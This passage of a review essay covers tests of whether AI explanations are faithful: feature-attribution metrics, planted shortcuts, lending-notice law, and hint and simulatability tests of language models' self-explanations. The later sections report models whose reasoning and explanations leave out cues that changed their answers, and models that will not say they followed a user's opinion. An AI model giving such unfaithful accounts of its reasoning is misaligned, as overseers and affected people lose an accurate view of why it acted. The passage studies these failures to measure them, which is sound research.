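ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each of 540 altered datasets. It also tests new networks, not the one that produced the explanations. Suppose again that every applicant with a low income also rents, and that the lender's model uses only income. An attribution that names income is correct. But if a researcher deletes everyone's income and retrains, the new model can learn the same pattern from renting and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then give the correct attribution a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend removing more and more inputs until accuracy drops suddenly, which would suggest that the last redundant input had been removed.

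A more recent objection is that ROAR rewards the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels that use no information about the model. Both used photos of birds:

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy after removing random pixels | Accuracy after removing one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
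| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing a rectangle of pixels from an image also removes their neighbours, which carry much of the same information and would remain if the removed pixels were scattered. Yeh and colleagues had proposed removing square patches for the same reason.

Blurring a heat map turns scattered dots into solid areas. It can't add any information about the model, because the blurring procedure uses only the map. Yet in the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues report that blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, covering three image collections, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurring also improved the score on ROAD, a later variant of ROAR, in 78 of 81 comparisons. Some of the improvements were small.

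This casts some doubt on the two methods that did best in Hooker and colleagues' comparison. The researchers noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels from all over the image. The two methods may have found the right objects, but some of their advantage could come from removing solid areas. Comparing them with a method that removes a random rectangle would help separate the two explanations.

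### Scrambling the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that everything a network has learned is in its parameters. Replacing those parameters with random numbers erases that learning, so an explanation that stays the same can't have been describing what the network learned.

Researchers randomised the network's parameters all at once, layer by layer until every layer was random, and one layer at a time with the others intact. After each change, they compared the new heat map with the original. In a related test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it had no real pattern to learn, and checked whether its maps differed from those of a normal network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided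 Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. Both had done well on other measures, but their maps didn't depend on the network's parameters or its training data.

This test can rule out methods that ignore the model, such as a program that outlines the edges in a photo, but it can't show that the remaining methods are accurate. A method that always ranked the inputs in reverse order of importance would pass, because its rankings would change along with the model.

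Failing may not be conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) found in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the results depend on the images. They created pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained a separate network to name each object. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network, so it passed the test it had failed on ordinary photos. It may have failed on the photos because the main object in a photo often has the strongest edges, so a map can highlight it even if the network has learned nothing.

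### Models with known reasons

Another advantage of Yona and Greenfeld's pictures was that the researchers knew which object determined the answer. Normally nobody knows a model's reasons, but researchers can solve this by planting a reason themselves.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a version for text by Bastings and colleagues. The researchers add a shortcut to the training data, such as a meaningless word that appears only in positive reviews. They confirm that the trained model uses the shortcut, then check whether each explanation method ranks that word among the most important. Confirming that the model uses the shortcut is essential because a method that misses the word has made no mistake if the model ignores it. This step also lets the researchers know what the model relies on, which they can't learn from human highlights.

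*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of the shortcut by training image classifiers on data that contain a planted cue at four different rates. The more often the cue appears, the less a classifier needs the real content of the image. Subtracting a classifier's accuracy on images with the cue from its accuracy on clean images shows how much it depends on the cue. Each explanation method scores a fixed list of real concepts, 26 for photos of faces and 103 for everyday scenes. For a good method, the average size of these scores should fall as accuracy on clean images falls, so the two should have a strong positive correlation.

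A correlation across four classifiers is weak evidence because it must reach 0.95 to be statistically significant. Averaging also hides mistakes about individual concepts. A method could confuse hair with glasses in every photo and still pass if its scores shrank at the right rate.

Bacha and George (2025) report in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* that conventional attributions failed to reveal planted shortcuts based on small patches in images. Their method revealed them by linking each prediction to particular regions of particular training images. This may be more useful than a heat map of the new image to someone trying to repair a model, because it points to the data that caused the problem.

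The most common criticism of these tests is that they are too easy. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) argues that earlier studies of text classifiers planted only extreme shortcuts, which reveal little about how shortcuts normally affect a model. It introduces a dataset of milder shortcuts with known effects. A method that finds a planted nonsense word might still miss a model's slight preference for reviews that mention a famous actor.

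The right explanation is also harder to identify when a model's reasons are milder and more realistic. The loan formula is fully visible, yet three different attributions for the same applicant are defensible. One correctly gives the effect of removing single facts, another gives the effect of removing pairs, and the Shapley values average each fact's effect over every order of removal. A benchmark based on this formula could safely penalise an attribution that attributed the decision to the applicant's age, which isn't an input. But to score the weight given to the missed payment, its designers would first have to decide what an attribution is supposed to mean.

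## Which faithfulness measure should be used when they disagree?

A lender checking its denial notices could choose from many faithfulness measures, and its choice could determine which notice scores best. It could test the measures themselves to find the most dependable one. It could also work out what it is supposed to claim in its notices, then pick a measure that checks that claim. Researchers have tried both approaches, and the lender probably needs both.

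### Are the measures consistent?

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Counting the words in a denial notice would be a reliable test, but not a valid test of faithfulness. An unreliable test can't be valid, however, so checking reliability is a useful first step.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested faithfulness measures on a network that sorted small photos into ten categories. They scored heat maps from four attribution methods on 10,000 photos. As a baseline, they added a program that outlines the edges in a photo without using the network. One of their measures was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages how far the network's confidence falls as pixels are replaced one after another. A large fall is good when researchers replace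 the most important pixels first, and a small fall is good when they start with the least important.

These two versions of AOPC gave nearly opposite rankings. A method that multiplies gradients by the input ranked best when the researchers replaced the most important pixels first, and worst when they replaced the least important pixels first. In the second test, the edge detector ranked best, although its maps contain no information about the network. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour also changed the top method in the first test to SHAP.

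The rankings also changed from photo to photo. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every photo and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat rankings with an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector.

A low alpha does not necessarily mean that the measure is invalid. An attribution method could be more faithful for photos of frogs than for photos of trucks, and a valid measure would then rank it differently on each. Disagreement between measures that scored the same maps is harder to justify. The correlation between AOPC (most important pixels first) and a measure that replaces one pixel at a time ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network, and they present their results as proof only that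 such measures can be unreliable.

A larger comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), found more agreement. It tested 13 attribution methods on models that process documents such as receipts and forms. Several faithfulness measures, including AOPC and sufficiency, ranked the methods similarly. Two did not agree with any of the others: a version of infidelity, and monotonicity, which checks whether the model's score keeps rising as inputs are restored in order of importance. These two also failed to separate the attribution methods clearly, and Saifullah and colleagues call them unreliable. But agreement among the rest is only weak evidence that they are valid, since measures that all work by removing inputs could share the same flaw.

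### Can they recognise a random explanation?

In one example from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared four explanations of why a network classified the line "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. LIME's explanation was the worst of the four by sufficiency but the best by a measure that counts how many words must be removed before the classification changes.

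To decide which measures to trust, one study paired explanations from real methods with random numbers and recorded how often the real explanation scored better on each measure. The study calls this rate diagnosticity. It tested two networks on three collections of film reviews or news articles, using 8,000 pairs for each combination of network and collection.

| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, simpler network | Average model runs per explanation |
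|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between a word's importance and the output without it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Random guessing would score 50%. The last measure scored much lower because removing one word rarely changes a decision, so most pairs tied, and ties count as failures. Monotonicity did much better here than in Saifullah and colleagues' comparison, but researchers calculate it in several ways, so the two results may not conflict.

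Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which combine high diagnosticity with few model runs. This is reasonable, but their test only checks whether a measure can tell a real method's explanation from random numbers. A lender choosing between two good attribution methods needs a measure that can tell those two apart, which is harder. The test also assumes that a real method's explanation is very likely to be more faithful than a random one, but Hooker and colleagues found that several popular methods did no better than random on images.

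The percentages may not carry over to other data either. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) ran a similar test on rescaled versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which scored only 39% and 35%. "Soft" versions, which remove more or less of each word depending on its attribution, scored 53% and 46%. The results varied more between tasks than between attribution methods. The soft versions also remove more information for some attribution methods than for others and may penalise some unfairly, so *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds a correction.

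### Tests with a known answer

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, avoided random explanations by using decision trees, which anyone can read. They trained the trees to calculate a number from the shapes in an image. The explanation for each image was the set of pixels the tree had checked, weighted by how useful each check had been in training. They considered these explanations perfect, so they expected perfect scores from the fidelity metrics.

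| Measure | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that none of the four measures is reliable enough for real use. But some of these failures come from what the researchers expected of the measures. Region perturbation, a form of AOPC, averages falls in the model's output, so its best possible value depends on the model. In the loan example, the model's scores range only from 0.1 to 0.9, so even a perfect explanation could not get more than 0.8. Infidelity tests whether an explanation's weights predict changes in the output. The trees' weights don't, so an explanation could identify exactly the right pixels and still fail.

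The fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is more worrying. The researchers produced both sets of explanations in the same way, and the most likely cause is that blacking out parts of a textured image creates inputs unlike any in the training data.

A measure can also score an unfaithful explanation as faithful. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* studies graph neural networks, which process connected items such as the atoms in a molecule. Some of these networks produce their own explanations, which can be completely unrelated to how they reach their answers. Most faithfulness measures can fail to detect this.

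### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues' analysis starts from what a measure does instead of how well it performs. They show that eight existing measures fit one formula:

faithfulness = combine over all *x*′ [ judge(*s*(*x*), *s*(*x*′)) ]

Here *s*(*x*) is the model's score for the original input and *s*(*x*′) is its score for an altered version. Whoever designs a measure has to choose which altered versions to compare, how to judge each comparison, and how to combine the judgements. Two of the eight measures show how much these choices can differ:

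| Choice | Comprehensiveness | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The input without the named reasons | The input without each possible group of facts of a fixed size |
| Judgement | How far the score falls | How far the score falls, paired with the total attribution of the removed facts |
| Combination | Average (of one number) | Correlation across the pairs |

For the notice "high debt and low income", comprehensiveness requires only one comparison. Faithfulness correlation requires three when removing one fact at a time. It also requires a separate attribution, because the notice contains no numbers.

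Shanklin and colleagues also prove that such choices can reverse a ranking. They construct a model with four yes-or-no inputs and three attributions for the same output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first, even though adding an input never lowers the model's score.

### Why do the measures disagree?

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement:

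- **Rival concepts.** People may disagree about what faithfulness is, as they do about fairness. For example, one person may require an explanation to match the model's internal calculations, while another cares only about its outputs.
- **Different specifications.** People may share a concept that leaves some details open, and fill in those details differently.
- **Measurement error.** People may agree on exactly what to measure, but use procedures that make different mistakes.

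The measures appear to disagree mainly because their specifications differ. All eight test an explanation against the model's outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. The formula also reproduces each measure's rankings exactly, so the measures define different quantities rather than estimating the same quantity with different errors.

Their other argument doesn't depend on the formula. Nobody can check whether a statement is accurate without knowing what it claims, and the usual forms of explanation don't specify what is being claimed. For example, people can read a rationale as either the claim that comprehensiveness tests or the one that sufficiency tests.

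The second argument is stronger. The formula covers only measures that compare a fixed model's outputs, so it guarantees the shared standard that the first argument relies on. It leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model, and any test that examines the model's internal calculations. If the lender replaced its scoring formula with a stored list of scores, all eight measures would give the same results, but someone who thinks faithfulness concerns the process would want a different explanation. So there are rival concepts of faithfulness, even if they don't explain why these eight measures disagree. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to measures that compare a fixed model's outputs.

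On their view, a measure can still be bad for any purpose, for example if it gives a good score to an explanation that has nothing to do with the model's decision. A measure may also test the right claim badly, for example by using altered inputs on which the model breaks down. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement values can be part of a measure's specification in one setting and a source of error in another.

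Faithfulness may not always be worth pursuing. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2024) call an explanation strictly faithful if changing anything it leaves out never affects the output, and changing anything it includes always does. They prove that for some graph neural networks, strictly faithful explanations contain no useful information. These networks respond differently to every input, so a strictly faithful explanation can't leave anything out.

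The notice "high debt and low income" meets the strict standard. But if the lender used a hundred facts and each one moved the score slightly, only the full list would qualify. This is a good reason not to demand perfect faithfulness, and partial faithfulness can still be useful. Azzolin and colleagues also show that strictly faithful explanations can be informative for two-part networks, in which one part selects the input for the other.

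A lender should therefore decide what it is claiming in its notices, choose a measure that tests this claim, and then check that the measure gives consistent results on the lender's own model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. That makes sense for researchers comparing methods, but a good score for one claim can't make up for a bad score on the claim the lender makes in the notice. The lender should also publish the measure's settings. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a company could secretly choose settings that make its explanations look faithful, and give loan approval as an example.

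### What American lenders have to tell applicants

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a denial. Under the official interpretation quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, a lender that uses a scoring system may give only reasons that the system scored, and may not leave out any principal reason. In the interpretation's two examples, the lender finds those reasons by identifying the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either people who just passed or all applicants.

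Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves in these notices, but this only works if the stated reasons are the real ones. The notices are also meant to help applicants see where they fell short and correct any errors in their records.

The rules around these notices have changed recently. In 2022 and 2023, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued guidance that lenders using complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. It withdrew this guidance in 2025 along with many other documents. In April 2026, it published a rule removing the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal even if the lender did not intend the harm. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) gives the effective date as July 21, 2026, and reports that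 the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

Neither change removed the duty to give accurate reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, lists the new rule's subjects as unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, but not denial notices. The notices also still help prevent discrimination, because they mainly target intentional discrimination. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* explains that intentional discrimination still includes using a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. If a lender used postcodes as a substitute for race, an accurate notice might reveal it.

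### Picking the reasons with Shapley values

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, Nair and colleagues, proposed a procedure for writing these notices in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues use it as their test case. It has four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
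3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

In the loan example, the Shapley values for the applicant with all three problems were equal when the reference applicant had none. The table shows the calculation behind them. Each row adds the problems in a different order and gives the rise in the score as each one joins:

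| Order | Missed payment | High debt | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, debt, income | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Payment, income, debt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Debt, payment, income | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Debt, income, payment | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Income, payment, debt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Income, debt, payment | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.267** | **0.267** | **0.267** |

Because of this tie, the procedure can't determine which factor to include in a notice with room for one reason. Using log-odds, a different scale for probabilities, instead of the raw score, as Nair and colleagues do, would not break the tie, because 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are evenly spaced on that scale too.

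Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure ranks notices of a given length in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation. This version replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference applicant's. For each group, it takes the fall in the score and the share of the notice's reasons that belong to the group, then correlates the two across groups. Each of the three possible one-reason notices gets a correlation of about 0.24. Writing the procedure this way makes it easier to ask whether the law supports each choice in it, and Shanklin and colleagues examine two of those choices.

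One is the reference applicant. They think the setting favours using someone who only just qualified, because the notice must explain why the lender denied the loan instead of approving it. The official interpretation's example of people who just passed supports this, as does the aim of showing applicants where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

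In the loan example, the highest score that still gets a loan is 0.5, and three kinds of applicant have it. Using them as references changes the result:

| Reference applicant's problems | Missed payment | High debt | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Missed payment | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Missed payment and high debt | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Missed payment and low income | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

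Every reference near the limit rules out the missed payment as a reason, which is helpful because correcting it alone would not get this applicant a loan. But the choice among the three still determines whether the notice lists debt, income or both equally as the reason. A lender could pick the reference that gives the reason it prefers, so it should set the rule for choosing one before it sees any applicants.

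The other choice is how to treat factors that work together. Shanklin and colleagues think the law leaves this open. In their log-odds example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if only this factor is corrected |
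|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the record of credit use contained an error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two problems is present. If an applicant has both, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shapley values avoid this by dividing the penalty between the two problems. The regulation doesn't require lenders to tell applicants how much each factor contributed, and it has no rule for dividing joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using Shapley values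 would have to justify that division and explain how the resulting notice helps applicants. They leave for future work how the procedure should judge and combine comparisons.

### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. They can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* lists eight high-risk areas, including education, employment and access to essential services such as loans. The right applies in all of them except critical infrastructure.

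The Act, as passed in 2024, set this right to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, so organisations should check the amended timetable before relying on the original date.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not specify a test of faithfulness, and Krutský and colleagues report that legal scholars disagree about whether the Act requires explanation methods at all. The researchers themselves consider faithfulness essential for every use. For someone who has been refused a loan, they would also prioritize explanations that are easy to understand, that an expert could check, and that suggest what to change.

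The European right is also broader than the American one. If a loan officer makes the final decision, an explanation of the system's role has to cover how much the officer relied on its score. None of the eight measures can check that part, because they compare only the model's outputs. The lender would need records of its officers' decisions, such as how often they overruled the model.

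## Do language models' own explanations reveal how they behave?

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application, makes the decision and writes the denial notice. The notice is a self-explanation, the model's own written account of why it gave an answer. Most of the faithfulness measures described so far need a number for each input or a list of the inputs that mattered. A sentence such as "your finances appear stretched" provides neither, so an evaluator can't tell exactly which inputs to remove to check whether the decision changes.

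Language models learn to explain themselves by imitating people's explanations of human decisions, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues note in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). A model can therefore write a sensible reason for a denial whether or not that reason affected the decision.

A language model can explain its answer afterwards or write out its reasoning before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Even this reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked the language model Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning, it attributed this choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model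 chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can look for such omissions by planting a cause themselves. A typical hint test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. If the answer changes to B, check whether the explanation mentions the professor.

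In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) credit a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues with drawing wide attention to the problem. In that paper, models interpreted the evidence selectively to reach the conclusion that a cue favoured, and their explanations almost never mentioned the cue.

A fair score has to count false confessions as well as omissions, because a model that always blamed the cue would never miss a real case. Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean of two success rates:

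G-mean = √(share of changed answers identified × share of unchanged answers identified)

The score is 1 if the explanations always correctly indicate whether the cue changed the answer, and 0 if they always attribute the answer to the cue or never do.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a recent version of the test on two Qwen models. Some prompts were multiple-choice exam questions with a planted cue. Others were Reddit posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, to which the researchers added the user's opinion. The model's answer always agreed with the cue, but in half the cases it would usually have given the same answer without the cue. They then asked the model why it had given that answer. For comparison, they asked Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, to explain the larger Qwen model's answers.

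| Explainer | Cue | Blamed the cue when it had changed the answer | Blamed the cue when it had not | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 1% | 1% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam cue | 9% | 1% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam cue | 38% | 3% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | User's opinion | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Exam cue | 91% | 36% | 0.76 |

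Neither Qwen model was willing to say that it had followed the user's opinion. Opus always said so, which was no more informative.

The result also depends on how researchers ask. When they asked Qwen3-8B whether its answer would change without the hint, it answered yes at least 99% of the time, whether or not that was true. When they asked it for a reason instead, it almost never cited the hint.

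### Why the signal fades

A hint test produces useful cases only when the hint changes the model's answer. If a hint changes 350 answers out of 1,000, researchers can check 350 explanations for an admission that the hint had an influence. If it changes only five, they can learn very little. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. It also affects tests that look for mistakes in a model's reasoning, since better models make fewer mistakes.

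Researchers are already running into this problem. Hase and Potts found that six of their cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, 35% of the time on average, but another six changed them only 16% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test only wrong answers, as earlier researchers had, but had to give this up because Qwen3.5-397B so rarely gave the same wrong answer consistently. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

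Hint tests are still useful for now. Even with the larger Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues found 150 cases in which the user's opinion changed the verdict. Opinions may keep working as cues for longer than fake exam answers, because a model can't look up the right answer to a question of manners. But if a model ignores every planted cue, the test doesn't show whether it explains its other decisions well.

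### Predicting answers to related questions

Chen and colleagues proposed applying the counterfactual simulation test, described earlier for feature attributions, to explanations in ordinary language. This test doesn't depend on tricking the model. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation gave the reader a false idea of the model.

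For each explanation, language models write several related questions. People then decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each one. They may use common sense to fill gaps, but have to follow the explanation wherever it is relevant. Questions that the explanation doesn't settle are left out, and the rest give two scores:

precision = correct predictions / questions that the explanation settles

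generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

Suppose the explanation is "all birds can fly" and the questions are "Can penguins fly?", "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can trout swim?" The explanation implies answers only to the two questions about birds. If the model says no for penguins and yes for sparrows, one of its two answers matches the explanation, so precision is 1/2. One of Chen and colleagues' measures of similarity is the fraction of words two questions have in common, ignoring very common words such as "can". The bird questions share one of their three remaining words, "fly", so their similarity is 1/3 and generality is 2/3.

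Both scores are necessary because a cautious explanation can be precise by implying very little. For example, "Eagles can fly because eagles have strong wings" would rarely mislead readers, but it wouldn't help them predict much.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, such as whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and don't eat pork, but then said it was not hard to find pork belly there. Average precision was about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning written before the answer was generally no more precise than explanations written afterwards.

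The plausibility ratings people gave the explanations had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01), although different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more accurate.

The main weakness of this test is that it has no baseline, unlike Hase and Bansal's, so a precision of 80% doesn't measure how much the explanations helped.

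### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues add the baseline. A second language model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a related question. It predicts the answer to the related question, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. They then calculate Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

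If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. If accuracy had started at 0.85, the same gain would give an NSG of 0.60. A negative NSG means that predictions were less accurate with the explanations than without them.

Dividing by the room for improvement makes it easier to compare easy and hard questions, but it also magnifies noise. When a predictor is already right 95% of the time, a one-percentage-point change in accuracy shifts NSG by 0.20.

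The related questions came from real records and were not invented by a language model. This avoids impossible cases, such as medically inconsistent patients, which Mayne and colleagues found an earlier method could produce. Each pair of questions differed in at most two facts. Six of the seven data sets covered subjects such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would quit, and the seventh contained moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit.

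The study tested 18 models on 7,000 question pairs, using five predictors. On average, explanations from every model improved the predictors' accuracy, with gains of 4 to 11 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 37%. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

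Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. Between roughly 5% and 15% of explanations did so, depending on the model, including 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the income data, misleading explanations were no more common when a person's race, sex or age changed, but they were more common when education or occupation did. They seem to result more from the models' trouble describing how they used relevant facts than from a tendency to hide bias.

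Some errors in predicting a language model's answers are unavoidable because the model may answer the same question differently each time. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have had an NSG of only 78%. The actual NSG was 36%, so randomness can't account for most of the shortfall.

Two very different sets of explanations can also have the same NSG. Suppose a predictor gets 70 out of 100 questions right without explanations. The NSG would be 0.30 if the explanations corrected nine mistakes and caused none, or if they corrected 25 and caused 16 new ones. A lender would have good reason to prefer the first set, so it should ask for the number of new mistakes as well as the NSG.

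### Does a model know something that others don't?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if another model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for both kinds of explanation, using the three strongest models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
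|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of what the predictors learned, such as the usual reasons for thinking a patient has heart disease, could therefore have come from another model.

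Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged knowledge in another way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, and trained a Llama model of similar size on the same data about Qwen. The Llama model predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same when they reversed the roles. This is compatible with the small advantage in the table, since these models answered yes-or-no questions after training rather than writing explanations, but it suggests that the advantage may not hold on other tasks.

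Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern when they compared self-explanations with feature attributions. They tested three small models on 1,204 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. An attribution method found the sentence or token that most influenced the answer to one question, and a template turned this into an explanation, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". A judge model then predicted the answer to the other question. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

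| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and tokens | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

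The choice between sentences and tokens made a large difference. Attributions rewritten in fluent wording did much worse than sentences in a plain template.

Step-by-step reasoning helped the judge most, by a wide margin, but much of its value was not specific to the model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge was predicting Llama and 18.2 on average when it was predicting the other two models. The reasoning may also have revealed some answers. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the model reasons that the passage doesn't mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question is when that office was founded. A judge that reads this reasoning needs to know little about the model to predict its answer.

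### The choice of questions and judge

Two researchers could test the same explanations and get very different gains, depending on the questions they use. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, an earlier paper by Hong and Roth, compared questions written freely by language models with questions altered by four fixed rules. One rule was to replace a key word with a related one, so that "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. The others were to replace "all" with "some", add background facts, and change an assumption behind the question.

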